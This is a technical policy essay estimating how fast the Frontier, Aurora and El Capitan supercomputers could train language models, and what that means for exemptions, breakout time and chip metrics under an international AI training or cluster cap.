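# Exascale national-laboratory supercomputers as possible AI training clusters under an international training cap

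## The three machines and what a training cap would limit

Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan are supercomputers that belong to the United States Department of Energy. Each is an exascale machine, meaning it can do at least 10^18 arithmetic operations per second on 64-bit numbers. The department bought Frontier and Aurora for open science, from fusion to cancer research, and El Capitan mainly for simulating nuclear weapons. Their processors can also train large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and AI agents. One proposal in AI governance is an international agreement to limit how much computing anyone may use to train an AI model. Its negotiators would have to decide how to treat government science machines. Exempting them would be the easiest choice, but it may create a loophole.

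### Nodes, accelerators and the interconnect

A supercomputer consists of thousands of computers, called nodes, working on one problem. Each node has ordinary processors (CPUs), which run the operating system and direct the work, and several accelerators, chips that do thousands of simple arithmetic operations at once and supply nearly all the speed. Most accelerators are GPUs, which were first designed for computer graphics. A network called the interconnect joins the nodes. In a galaxy simulation, for example, each node repeatedly needs results from the nodes simulating neighbouring regions, and its accelerators sit idle if the network is slow.

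Frontier has 9,856 nodes, each with one CPU and four AMD MI250X accelerators, according to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's (OLCF) *Frontier User Guide*. (Older descriptions give about 9,400 nodes.) Each MI250X package contains two dies, called GCDs, and software treats each GCD as a separate GPU. Frontier therefore has 39,424 GPUs if one counts packages, or 78,848 if one counts GCDs. The two GCDs in a package can exchange 200 gigabytes per second, but the eight GCDs in a node share only 100 gigabytes per second of bandwidth to the interconnect. Programmers therefore try to keep the heaviest traffic inside the node, in both simulation and AI training.

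### Why simulation needs 64 bits and training does not

A computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, and using more bits allows greater precision. FP64, the 64-bit format, keeps about 16 decimal digits, while BF16, a 16-bit format, keeps between two and three, so 256 plus 1 comes out as 256. A simulation advances in small time steps, each starting from the result of the one before, so rounding errors can accumulate over millions of steps. The quantity of interest is also often a small difference between two large numbers, which is lost when those numbers are rounded coarsely. Most simulation codes therefore use FP64.

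Training tolerates more rounding error. It improves a model through a long series of small corrections, and the software estimates each one from a sample of text. These estimates are already noisy, so a little rounding adds little to the noise. The software usually also keeps a more precise copy of the model so that small corrections do not vanish as the 1 did above. A 16-bit number takes a quarter of the memory of a 64-bit one, and accelerators can process many more of these smaller numbers per second. Newer chips also support 8-bit numbers (FP8).

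In training, a number format's range can matter more than its precision. BF16 and FP16 both use 16 bits, but BF16 has fewer digits of precision and covers a much wider range. OLCF advises machine-learning users to prefer BF16 because the MI250X turns the smallest FP16 values into zero, which causes some models to fail to train.

In insideHPC's *A Look Inside the AMD-HPE Blade that Drives Frontier* (2022), the manufacturers said that the same matrix units in Frontier's MI250X chips work on 16-, 32- and 64-bit numbers. So Frontier has no separate AI part that an inspector could ask Oak Ridge to remove.

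### How training uses up arithmetic

A language model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feed them to the model. At each position, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The training software compares those probabilities with the token that came next, works backwards through the formula to find how each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce it. It repeats this with more text, often for trillions of tokens. On a large machine, thousands of accelerators process different texts or hold different pieces of the model, and they must combine their results at every step.

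The arithmetic is easy to estimate. On the way forward, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 operations. The backward pass costs about twice as much, another 4. Hence the usual rule:

training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Here, FLOP means the total number of operations, while FLOP/s is the rate at which a machine does them. Training a small model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of text takes 6 × 10^9 × (2 × 10^10) = 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. A machine that sustained 10^18 FLOP/s in training would finish in 120 seconds. With a hundred times the parameters and a hundred times the text, training would take 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, and the same machine would need 14 days.

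The rule is rough. It leaves out some extra computation for long texts, and only the parameters in use count for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token.

### Who owns the machines and who gets to use them

TOP500, the usual ranking of supercomputers, is published twice a year and is based on a benchmark called HPL. In HPL, a machine solves a random system of linear equations, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2024), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear warheads. The top ten systems in November 2026 were unchanged from June, with LineShine, a Chinese machine in Shenzhen, first, El Capitan second, Frontier third and Aurora fourth (TOP500, 2026). HPL runs in FP64, so these ranks are a poor guide to how fast a machine would train a model. The scores and power figures below come from TOP500.

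| Machine | Laboratory | Accelerators | In full service | HPL score (10^18 FLOP/s) | Power (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore, California | 44,416 AMD MI300A | September 2025 | 1.809 | 29.7 |
| Frontier | Oak Ridge, Tennessee | 39,424 AMD MI250X | April 2023 | 1.353 | 24.6 |
| Aurora | Argonne, Illinois | 63,744 Intel Data Center GPU Max | January 2025 | 1.012 | 38.7 |

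The department's Office of Science runs Frontier and Aurora as shared facilities for outside researchers. Frontier opened with more than 1,200 users and over 160 research problems, according to *Exascale blastoff*, Oak Ridge's account of the launch. Aurora followed almost two years later. *Aurora's First Year*, from the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility, describes work on the machine that combines simulation with AI, such as predicting how viruses evolve.

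Researchers compete for most of the time on both machines. The largest programme, INCITE, allocates up to 60 percent of the available node-hours (one node for one hour), according to OLCF's *DOE's INCITE program seeks proposals for 2027 to advance science and engineering* (2026). A second programme, ALCC, allocates 10 to 30 percent, according to insideHPC's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Issues 2026 Call for Proposals* (2025). The directors of the two computing centres can also grant time at their discretion. INCITE accepts applications from any researcher or research organisation in the world, and panels of scientists review them (INCITE, 2026). In one recent round it received 143 proposals for more than 141 million node-hours, an average of about a million each. A project of that size would use all of Frontier for roughly four days.

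Companies can apply too. Time at Office of Science facilities is free for work that users publish openly, and users with proprietary work pay the full cost (Barker, 2023, *Welcome to the February 2023 Frontier Training Workshop*). An exemption for "Frontier" would therefore cover foreign academics and private firms as well as government scientists.

El Capitan has a different purpose, which is to help the NNSA judge whether ageing warheads still work. The NNSA has relied on simulation, together with laboratory experiments, to do this since the United States stopped underground nuclear tests in 1992. El Capitan can run 170 high-resolution 3D simulations of this kind in a day, or 3,000 standard ones, according to LLNL (2026), the Livermore laboratory's annual report. Livermore unveiled the machine in November 2024, used it at first for unclassified research, then moved it to a classified network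 and began classified production in September 2025.

Only the three weapons laboratories, Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia, share El Capitan. According to *El Capitan Systems Getting Started Workshop* (Pankajakshan, Day and colleagues, 2025), the laboratories divide 40 percent of the time evenly for long-running projects, and proposals compete for the other 60 percent. An ordinary job could use at most 4,096 of the 11,104 nodes, for at most 24 hours. These limits would slow a long training run but not prevent it, because training software can save its state and resume in the next job. The limits are also only settings in the scheduling software, and Livermore already lifts them for users it grants dedicated time.

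Livermore also has Tuolumne, an unclassified machine with the same architecture as El Capitan and about a tenth of its size. It has 1,152 nodes and 4,608 MI300A chips, by LLNL's count. The laboratory's researchers compete for time in a programme called Grand Challenge, whose top awards reach 200,000 node-hours across Tuolumne and the laboratory's other unclassified machines. Outsiders can learn how El Capitan's hardware behaves from Tuolumne, but not what El Capitan is running.

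### Two kinds of cap

An agreement could limit AI training in two ways, and a science machine could fall foul of either.

A *training cap* is an upper limit on the total FLOP that anyone may use to train one model. It applies only to training, so a supercomputer that only runs climate simulations never breaches it, however fast the machine is. Even a slow machine can breach the cap if it trains one model for long enough. If the cap were 10^24 FLOP, a machine sustaining 10^18 FLOP/s would reach it in under twelve days, and one a tenth as fast would reach it in just under four months.

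A *cluster cap* is an upper limit on the computing capacity that an operator may network together without monitoring. It applies regardless of what the hardware is used for. Capacity can be measured in H100-equivalents, where one is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip, or 990 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. For illustration, suppose the cap were 1,000 H100-equivalents, or about 10^18 FLOP/s. Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan all exceed that on the HPL benchmark, which uses 64-bit arithmetic, and their accelerators are faster in 16-bit. Each machine would immediately need monitoring or an exemption, even if nobody had ever trained a model on it.

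The case for capping hardware as well as training rests largely on *breakout time*, the time a party would need to reach the forbidden result after deciding to break an agreement. The term comes from nuclear diplomacy, where it usually means the time a state would need to produce enough fissile material for one bomb. For AI training, it includes the time to prepare a suitable machine and the time to run the training. A state without a large cluster has to obtain chips, construct a building and find tens of megawatts of power, and other states have a fair chance of noticing. A state with an exempt exascale machine has already done this. Once it has data, working software and an order to clear the queue, its breakout time is little more than the length of the run. Yearly inspections would be too infrequent to stop a run that takes two weeks.

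### The question an exemption raises

There are decent reasons to want an exemption. A training cap is not aimed at fusion and climate researchers, and it is hard to imagine the United States letting foreign inspectors review the jobs on a computer it uses in place of nuclear tests.

These machines use the same kind of hardware as AI data centres. El Capitan's MI300A is closely related to the MI300X, which AMD sells for AI work. Pankajakshan and colleagues showed that the MI300X has extra GPU dies where the MI300A has CPU cores. The Energy Department also treats AI training as compatible with these machines' purpose. In an executive order published in the Federal Register (2025), President Donald Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a national programme of AI for science, and told the energy secretary to provide it with computing resources, including national-laboratory supercomputers, "capable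 of supporting large-scale model training, simulation, and inference". Aurora already serves the mission, according to ALCF's *Genesis Mission*. The mission's infrastructure team at DOE plans for training models with hundreds of billions to a trillion parameters. These are still plans, and the department is also adding newer AI systems that may do much of the work. But the plans make it hard to argue that science and AI training are separate uses that a treaty could tell apart by where a machine is housed.

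An agreement that exempts these machines because they do science might also exempt the training of AI models on them. The harm this could do depends largely on the machines' speed. If none of the three could finish a forbidden training run in a useful time, even a carelessly worded exemption would do little harm.

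## Working out how fast each machine could train a model

The best-known speeds for these machines are for 64-bit arithmetic, so their training speeds have to be estimated from chip specifications. The initial estimate is the number of accelerators times the peak throughput of one accelerator in the number format used for training, converted to H100-equivalents. *Peak throughput* is the highest FLOP/s the hardware could reach in a given format if every arithmetic unit were always busy. Real runs never reach this peak, so the estimate then has to be discounted for idle time and out-of-service nodes.

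### Frontier and El Capitan

Frontier has 39,424 MI250X packages. AMD (2022) lists 383 trillion FLOP/s per package in both BF16 and FP16, and OLCF (2023) lists 191.5 trillion for each GCD, which is half of that, as it should be. The machine's 16-bit peak is therefore

39,424 packages × 383 × 10^12 ≈ 15.1 × 10^18 FLOP/s

Multiplying 78,848 GCDs by 191.5 trillion gives the same answer. Some estimates are about 14.4 × 10^18 because they assume 75,264 GCDs, the number in 9,408 nodes. The catalogue entry *Frontier (HPE Cray EX) Exascale Supercomputer* describes about 74 cabinets of 128 nodes, while OLCF now lists 77. The three extra cabinets explain most of the difference.

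A chip's peak 16-bit speed can depend on the format. AMD's previous chip, the MI100, ran BF16 at half the speed of FP16. Developers now mostly train in BF16, so the BF16 peak is the relevant one.

El Capitan has 44,416 MI300A chips, and AMD's specification gives each about 981 trillion FLOP/s in BF16. Pankajakshan and colleagues showed that each chip has six GPU dies with 38 compute units each, or 228 units in all. Each unit can do 2,048 16-bit operations per clock cycle, at up to 2.1 billion cycles per second, so the total for the chip matches AMD's figure. The whole machine's peak is 43.6 × 10^18 FLOP/s, nearly three times Frontier's.

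The MI300A is twice as fast in FP8 as in 16-bit formats, which raises El Capitan's peak to about 87 × 10^18 operations per second. A training run would speed up by less than double, because developers usually keep the steps most sensitive to rounding error in 16 or 32 bits. Frontier and Aurora would gain nothing, since their accelerators have no FP8 mode.

### Aurora's nominal and measured speeds

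Aurora is harder, because its accelerators measure at about half their nominal speed. Allen, Anchell and colleagues (2025), in *Aurora*, describe a GPU with 128 cores, each containing eight matrix engines that are 4,096 bits wide. An engine that wide can handle 256 16-bit numbers per cycle, with one multiplication and one addition for each, so it does 512 operations. At the top clock speed of 1.6 billion cycles per second, the nominal peak is

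128 × 8 × 512 × 1.6 × 10^9 ≈ 839 × 10^12 FLOP/s

With 63,744 GPUs, Aurora would reach 53.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s and be the fastest of the three machines. But when Allen and colleagues ran BF16 matrix multiplications on the GPUs available at the time, the median result was 420 trillion FLOP/s per GPU. At that rate, the whole machine would reach 26.8 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

The likely reason is power, since each GPU is designed to draw 500 watts and can lower its clock speed to stay within that limit. The same gap appears in FP64, where the nominal peak is about 52 trillion operations per second and the measured rate was 29 trillion. Even the FP64 peak that TOP500 lists for Aurora, 1.98 × 10^18 operations per second, works out at only 31 trillion per GPU, far too low for a chip running at top speed.

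Aurora's measured figure is the better guide to training. But comparing it with the nominal figures for Frontier and El Capitan slightly understates Aurora's relative speed, because the chips in those machines would also fall short of their nominal figures in a test. El Capitan's real lead over Aurora is probably smaller than 43.6 to 26.8.

Aurora counts as about 54,000 H100-equivalents by its nominal peak and 27,000 by the measured rate, so an agreement that caps cluster size would have to state which figure it uses. Nominal peaks are easier to check because inspectors can read them off a data sheet.

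Each machine's CPUs can also do 16-bit arithmetic, but they hardly affect the total. On Aurora, Allen and colleagues measured about 23 trillion FLOP/s per CPU in BF16, so all 21,248 CPUs together would add less than 2 percent.

### From peak throughput to training speed

*Utilisation* is the share of peak throughput that a real training run achieves. To measure it, one takes the arithmetic the training needed, by the rule from the previous section, and divides by what the hardware could have done in the same time:

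utilisation = (6 × parameters × training tokens) ÷ (seconds × peak FLOP/s)

Suppose a team trained a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, using all of Frontier for three days. The training needed 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Three days are 259,200 seconds, so the machine sustained about 4.6 × 10^18 FLOP/s, a utilisation of 31 percent. The rest of the time, the arithmetic units were waiting for data from memory or other nodes, or doing work not counted in the 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

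Published utilisation figures are not always comparable. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and recomputes them on the backward pass. If it does this for the whole model, the arithmetic rises from 6 to 8 operations per parameter per token. Some developers count that repeated work, which can make utilisation look a third higher although the training is no faster. Utilisation also depends on which peak rate is used as the denominator. A run on Aurora that achieved 30 percent of the measured peak would achieve only 15 percent of the nominal one.

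Some nodes are always broken or under repair. Benchmark runs on Aurora give a rough idea of how many nodes a single job can use. The best HPL run used 9,234 of the 10,624 nodes (87 percent) and the best HPL-MxP run used 9,500 (89 percent), while Allen and colleagues list several application benchmarks on 10,240 (96 percent). A team would also want to hold a few nodes in reserve during a long training run.

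The table assumes that 90 percent of the nodes are available and that utilisation is 30 percent. The utilisation figure is a placeholder until the next two sections, which cover real training runs. Aurora's row uses the measured rate.

| Machine | Accelerators | 16-bit speed of each (10^12 FLOP/s) | Whole machine (10^18 FLOP/s) | H100-equivalents | Assumed training speed (10^18 FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
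| Frontier | 39,424 | 383 | 15.1 | 15,300 | 4.1 |
| Aurora | 63,744 | 420 | 26.8 | 27,100 | 7.2 |
| El Capitan | 44,416 | 981 | 43.6 | 44,000 | 11.8 |

The H100-equivalents are the whole-machine speeds divided by 990 trillion. They compare arithmetic only, and ignore differences in memory and interconnect.

The calculation also works for part of a machine. El Capitan ordinarily limits a job to 4,096 nodes, which contain 16,384 chips with a combined 16-bit peak of 16.1 × 10^18 FLOP/s. So an ordinary job on El Capitan can have more training capacity than the whole of Frontier. Under the illustrative cluster cap of 1,000 H100-equivalents, an operator would need to monitor any job on more than about 250 El Capitan nodes or 650 Frontier nodes.

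### Why TOP500 scores are too low

El Capitan's 16-bit peak is 24 times its TOP500 score. The ratio is 11 for Frontier and 26 for Aurora, using Aurora's measured rate. Judging whether these machines could break a training cap by their TOP500 scores would underestimate their speed by about these factors, before any reduction for utilisation.

Most of the gap comes from the number format. The area of a multiplier circuit grows roughly with the square of the length of the numbers it multiplies, so many more 16-bit multipliers than 64-bit ones fit in the same space. An MI250X is four times as fast in 16-bit as in 64-bit matrix arithmetic, and an MI300A is eight times as fast. The rest comes from comparing a TOP500 score, which is a measured speed, with a peak, which is a theoretical maximum.

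Lower precision also changes the order of the machines. LineShine is first on TOP500, but it has no GPUs and speeds up much less than the machines that have them. On HPL-MxP, a second benchmark that allows lower precision, it entered in fourth place in June 2026, with 7.92 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

### What HPL-MxP measures

Journalists and manufacturers often cite a machine's HPL-MxP score as its AI speed. HPL-MxP uses the same kind of equations as HPL, but the machine can do most of the work in lower precision. *HPL-MxP Benchmark* (Dongarra and Luszczek, 2025) describes two stages. The machine first factorises the matrix in low precision, rewriting it as the product of two triangular matrices, and uses these to find an approximate solution quickly. It then improves that solution step by step in FP64. HPL-AI's *Rules* require the final answer to be as accurate as if the whole calculation had used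 64 bits.

The score is the number of operations that ordinary HPL would need, about two-thirds of the cube of the number of equations, divided by the running time. It is therefore the speed that a machine using only 64-bit arithmetic would have needed to finish as quickly.

| Machine | HPL (10^18 FLOP/s) | HPL-MxP (10^18 FLOP/s) | HPL-MxP as share of 16-bit speed in the table above |
|---|---|---|---|
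| El Capitan | 1.809 | 16.7 | 38% |
| Aurora | 1.012 | 11.6 | 43% |
| Frontier | 1.353 | 11.4 | 75% |

El Capitan's HPL-MxP score comes from Ferreira's *AMD-Powered El Capitan Supercomputer Rips 17.41 PetaFLOPS To Stay #1 Globally*, and the scores for Frontier and Aurora come from HPE (2025), the company that built all three machines. Frontier's score may be out of date, because HPE (2026) placed Frontier ahead of Aurora in June 2026 without giving scores, and Aurora's score has not changed since 2024.

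These scores mostly measure how fast the chips multiply large low-precision matrices because, as the technical note *HPL-MxP* points out, the factorisation takes nearly all the time in very large runs. Training also involves many of these multiplications, but it includes many smaller operations that depend on memory speed, and the accelerators must combine their results at every step, so the scores are not training speeds. HPL-MxP also needs less communication than HPL because it uses matrices whose rows the nodes don't have to keep reordering to limit rounding errors.

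A fixed discount would not convert the scores into training speeds either. El Capitan is 2.9 times as fast as Frontier by 16-bit peak, but only 1.5 times as fast by HPL-MxP. The interconnect is one likely reason. Nodes in both machines have four network connections of the same speed, but an El Capitan node does 2.6 times as much 16-bit arithmetic, so it is more likely to wait for the network. That could slow training too, but how much depends on how the software divides up the model.

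The scores also depend on the numerical precision the rules allow. According to the same technical note, some operators began submitting FP8 results around November 2025. Going from 16 bits to 8 roughly doubles the score, although the problem and the required accuracy stay the same. The organisers responded by requiring at least 16 bits.

### How Aurora reached its scores

Aurora's benchmark runs show how much work it takes to use a whole exascale machine for one job. *HPL and HPL-MxP at Exascale on Aurora* (Goto, Ibeid and colleagues, 2026) describes three benchmarking campaigns by engineers from Intel and Argonne.

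| Campaign | HPL nodes | HPL (10^18 FLOP/s) | HPL-MxP nodes | HPL-MxP (10^18 FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 5,439 | 0.585 | – | – |
| May 2024 | 9,234 | 1.012 | 9,234 | 10.6 |
| November 2024 | 9,234 | 1.012 | 9,500 | 11.64 |

HPL performance improved almost entirely because the runs used more of the machine. Between the first two campaigns, the number of nodes rose by 70 percent and the speed per node by only 2 percent. Keeping the speed per node steady at that scale was still an achievement, because larger jobs usually lose more time to communication.

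In these runs the GPUs did the large matrix multiplications, while the CPUs handled the smaller steps and the network traffic. The engineers moved data between CPU and GPU while the GPUs were still calculating, and gave different kinds of traffic separate network connections. Brief network faults kept causing problems because one delayed process could hold up a whole column of others. The engineers replaced one group operation, in which every process waits for the rest, with direct messages between pairs of processes, which seemed to reduce the stalls.

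For HPL-MxP, the engineers stored the matrix in BF16. Each number took a quarter of the memory it took in HPL, so they could solve for twice as many unknowns, about 58 million instead of 29 million. That is eight times as much arithmetic by the benchmark's formula, but Aurora finished in about three hours, compared with more than four for HPL.

Between May and November 2024, the HPL-MxP score rose by about 10 percent. Using slightly more nodes accounted for 3 points of that. The other main known change was that the team began using the CPUs' own low-precision matrix units. Goto and colleagues treat the remaining 7 percent as an upper limit on their contribution, because other conditions also differed and they had no machine time for controlled tests.

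After November 2024, Argonne gave the full-system time to science projects, and as of September 2026 nobody had submitted a newer result. A team therefore cannot count on reaching full speed on the day it gets the machine, and any delay adds to breakout time. The delay would be shorter if the laboratory already had tuned training software, which its own AI projects would give it a legitimate reason to develop.

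### Figures that mislead

Errors in published figures are often a factor of two, because software treats each accelerator package on Frontier or Aurora as two devices. Multiplying Frontier's 78,848 GCDs by the 383 trillion FLOP/s of a whole package gives 30 × 10^18 FLOP/s, double the correct figure. Multiplying the number of packages by the speed of a single GCD gives 7.5 × 10^18, half the correct figure.

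The Next Platform's *Sometimes The Best AI Accelerator Is The 37,888 GPUs You Already Have* mixes the two counts when it describes a training experiment on Frontier. It compares the experiment's 3,072 GPUs with the machine's 37,888, which suggests that the job used 8 percent of Frontier. But the experimenters counted eight GPUs per node, so their 3,072 were GCDs, while the 37,888 are packages. The job therefore used about 4 percent of the machine.

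On Aurora, AI software usually treats each half of a GPU as a separate device, so a node with six GPUs appears to have twelve. El Capitan's chips normally appear as one GPU each, but users can split each chip into three or six virtual GPUs. With the six-way split, the machine would appear to have 266,496 GPUs. A treaty that limited the number of GPUs would need to define a GPU as one physical package. Limiting FLOP/s instead would avoid the problem.

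Another factor of two comes from sparsity, a feature that lets some chips skip part of the arithmetic when a matrix contains zeros in a fixed pattern. Manufacturers often advertise the speed with this feature on. The Next Platform gives 989 trillion FLOP/s for an H100 in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic and just under 2,000 trillion with sparsity. Large training runs seldom use sparsity, so the lower figure is the right one for calculating H100-equivalents. Dividing Frontier's peak by the higher figure would reduce the estimate for the machine from 15,300 H100-equivalents to about 7,600.

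Manufacturers sometimes combine sparsity with a change of number format. A slide reproduced by Pankajakshan and colleagues, marked as preliminary, projected that the MI300A would have more than eight times the AI training performance of the MI250X. The ratio of their peak speeds is 2.6 if both chips use 16-bit arithmetic, and 5.1 if the MI300A uses FP8 while the MI250X uses 16 bits. It passes eight only if sparsity is also included.

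The term "AI exaflops" has no fixed meaning. The Tom's Hardware article *Intel-powered Aurora supercomputer fails to dethrone AMD-powered Frontier on Top500 list, again* reported Aurora's first HPL-MxP score as "10.6 AI Exaflops". Other announcements use the term for a 16-bit peak, or for an FP8 peak with sparsity. By the FP8 definition, El Capitan would have about 174 AI exaflops, four times its 16-bit peak without sparsity and ten times its HPL-MxP score. Negotiators should ask which number format a figure uses, whether it includes sparsity, and whether anyone measured it.

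Goto and colleagues' figure of 78.8 percent "parallel scaling efficiency" for Aurora is also easy to misread. It is the speed per node in the full HPL run as a share of the speed of one node working alone. The same run reached only 51 percent of the machine's 64-bit peak, and neither figure measures utilisation during training.

### Total Processing Performance

A cap could also measure chips in a way that takes account of precision. United States export controls do this with *Total Processing Performance* (TPP):

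TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × length of the numbers in bits

The rules count a multiplication and an addition as two operations, exclude sparsity, and use whichever format gives the highest result. The 2023 version set its main threshold at a TPP of 4,800. An MI250X does 95.7 trillion operations per second in 64-bit matrix arithmetic, which gives a TPP of 95.7 × 64 ≈ 6,125. Its 16-bit speed is 383 trillion operations per second, so the result is nearly the same, at 383 × 16 = 6,128. The table adds AMD's figures for the MI300A and Nvidia's for the H100.

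| Chip | FP64 matrix speed (10^12 FLOP/s) | TPP in FP64 | 16-bit speed (10^12 FLOP/s) | TPP in 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI250X | 95.7 | 6,125 | 383 | 6,128 |
| MI300A | 122.6 | 7,846 | 981 | 15,690 |
| H100 | 67 | 4,288 | 989 | 15,824 |

Frontier's chip, the MI250X, has practically the same TPP in 64-bit and 16-bit formats, because one 64-bit operation counts as much as four 16-bit ones and the chip is four times as fast in 16-bit. The two newer chips have a much higher TPP in 16-bit than in 64-bit. The highest TPP for all three is therefore the 16-bit one (FP8 gives the same result on the newer chips), so a cap based on TPP would rank them just as H100-equivalents do.

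TPP would overstate how fast a chip built purely for simulation could train a model. A chip that matched the MI250X in FP64 but was no faster in 16-bit than in FP64 would still have a TPP of about 6,125, although it could train a model only a quarter as fast as the MI250X. A cap based on TPP would count such chips as if they were good at AI, and their owners would have a fair case for an exemption.

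Negotiators could avoid this by counting only formats of 16 bits or fewer. Machines that are slow at training would then be less likely to reach the cap, so fewer would need an exemption. The change would not help Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan, because their accelerators are also fast in 16-bit arithmetic.

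## What training language models on Frontier has shown

Several teams have trained language models on Frontier or run short speed tests there, so we can check the 30 percent utilisation assumed above against their results. A well-tuned run on up to a tenth of the machine comes close to that figure. Utilisation falls when a run uses more of Frontier, and may be closer to 15 percent for the whole machine.

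### The trillion-parameter test

In December 2023, Oak Ridge researchers published measurements of how fast Frontier could train models of three sizes. Dash, Lyngaas and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models*, reported these speeds:

| Parameters | Speed per GCD (10^12 FLOP/s) | Share of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|
| 22 billion | 73.5 | 38.4% |
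| 175 billion | 69.2 | 36.1% |
| 1 trillion | 61.2 | 32.0% |

The team ran the largest model on up to 3,072 GCDs. The speed per GCD held steady, so the total was about 188 × 10^15 FLOP/s. That is 32 percent of the peak of 3,072 GCDs but only 16 percent of the peak of 3,072 packages, which confirms that the job used about 4 percent of Frontier, not 8. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Going big* gives the job's size as 384 nodes, which is also about 4 percent of the machine.

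Dash and colleagues only measured throughput for a trillion-parameter model on Frontier and did not produce a trained model, as they said in their introduction. They ran the model for ten iterations, or ten rounds of corrections to its parameters. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the tests took a few hours and about 100 million tokens, roughly a ten-thousandth of the text needed for full training. Many headlines still said that the team had trained a trillion-parameter model, and the systems engineer Glenn Lockwood objected to this in *A closer look at "training" a trillion-parameter model on Frontier*.

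A test this short shows that the model fits on the machine and how fast the machine does the arithmetic, but not whether the model would have learned properly or how often hardware faults would have interrupted a run lasting months. One reason to doubt that the model would have learned properly is that Dash and colleagues used FP16, a number format that OLCF warns can make training fail on these accelerators.

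Lockwood still thought the work important, because it showed that standard training software could run efficiently on a machine with no Nvidia parts. His conclusion that AMD's accelerators were on the same footing as Nvidia's for training goes too far. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, had tested a model of the same size on 3,072 Nvidia A100s and reached 502 × 10^15 FLOP/s, 2.7 times the Frontier result. Faster chips and higher utilisation (52 percent against 32) each account for a factor of about 1.6.

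The more important result for a training cap may be that the training settings are now public. A team that wanted to train a very large model on Frontier could start from them, which would shorten the preparation part of its breakout time.

### How the software splits a model

Each GCD has 64 gigabytes of memory. During training, the software stores several numbers for every parameter: a 16-bit copy for the arithmetic, a 32-bit copy that keeps small corrections from being rounded away, the latest correction (the gradient), and a running average of past corrections (the optimizer state). Dash and colleagues put the total at 14 bytes per parameter. At that rate, one GCD can hold at most about 4.5 billion parameters, and a trillion-parameter model needs 14 terabytes, which takes at least 219 GCDs. Intermediate results take up additional memory.

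The software therefore has to divide the model, and it can do so in several ways.

*Data parallelism* is the simplest way to divide the training work. Each GCD, or group of GCDs, holds a complete copy of the model and processes different text. After each step the copies average their gradients so that they stay identical. This needs little communication, but it doesn't help fit a model too big for one GCD.

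A language model is a stack of similar layers, each consisting mainly of large matrices. *Tensor parallelism* splits each matrix into strips and gives one to each GCD. The GCDs must combine their partial results within every layer, in both the forward and backward passes. This is practical only over fast links, so Dash and colleagues advise keeping tensor parallelism inside a single node.

*Pipeline parallelism* gives each GCD, or group of GCDs, a few consecutive layers. Text passes from one stage to the next as on an assembly line, and only the results at the boundaries cross the network. The drawback is idle time. The text goes forward through the stages and the corrections come back in reverse order, so late stages have nothing to do at the start and end of each step, and early stages wait in between for the backward pass to reach them. In the simplest schedule,

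idle time ÷ working time ≈ (stages − 1) ÷ pieces of text sent through per step

In *sharded data parallelism*, each GCD works on its own text but permanently stores only a slice of the model. Just before computing a layer, the GCDs collect its slices from one another, and they discard the copies after use. This saves a lot of memory but causes a lot of traffic between GCDs. A milder form shards only the optimizer state.

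For the trillion-parameter test, Dash and colleagues combined these methods, splitting each layer across the 8 GCDs of a node and dividing the model's 128 layers into 64 stages. One copy of the model therefore occupied 512 GCDs, each holding an eighth of two layers, or about 2 billion parameters. Each copy processed 1,600 pieces of text per step, which kept idle time to 63 ÷ 1,600, or about 4 percent of working time. Six copies filled the 3,072 GCDs.

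These settings also explain why the speed per GCD did not fall between 1,024 and 3,072 GCDs. At the reported speed, one step took about ten minutes. Averaging the gradients between copies would take only a second or two, even over Frontier's network, so adding copies barely slowed each step.

### Models that teams trained on Frontier

Researchers have also trained models to completion on Frontier, though much smaller ones. According to the paper *FORGE*, Oak Ridge trained a family of models of that name on 257 billion tokens from more than 200 million scientific articles. A later OLCF benchmark description, also titled *FORGE*, lists three models with 1.4, 13 and 22.4 billion parameters. A second family, MatGPT, is for materials science. In *Comparative Study of Large Language Model Architectures on Frontier*, Yin, Bose and colleagues (2024) trained versions of MatGPT with 1.7 and 6.7 billion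 parameters on 15 billion tokens, mostly from paper abstracts.

A third model, Huginn, took far more computing than either. It passes its input through the same few layers about 32 times, so with 3.5 billion parameters it needed nearly as much arithmetic as an ordinary model with 32 billion, according to *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025). Its academic team used 4,096 GCDs, about 5 percent of Frontier, mostly in early December 2024.

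The table works out utilisation from the 6-operation rule and the published training speeds or times. For Huginn it uses the 32-billion equivalent.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | GCDs | Training compute (FLOP) | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MatGPT, small | 1.7 billion | 15 billion | 256 | 1.5 × 10^20 | 21% |
| MatGPT, large | 6.7 billion | 15 billion | 256 | 6.0 × 10^20 | 21% |
| FORGE, largest | 22.4 billion | 257 billion | 1,024 | 3.5 × 10^22 | 18% |
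| Huginn | 3.5 billion | 795 billion | 4,096 | about 1.5 × 10^23 | 24–29% |

Most of these figures are well below the speeds in short tests. Yin and colleagues reported 76 to 81 trillion FLOP/s per GCD for MatGPT, about 40 percent of peak, and up to 84 trillion on a single node. But the training times they gave, 4.1 and 16.5 hours, imply only half that speed. Interruptions, repeated passes over the text or a method that counts more operations could each explain part of the gap. The FORGE figure comes from OLCF's benchmark speed of 261,000 tokens per second on 128 nodes. At that speed, training the largest model would take about 11 days.

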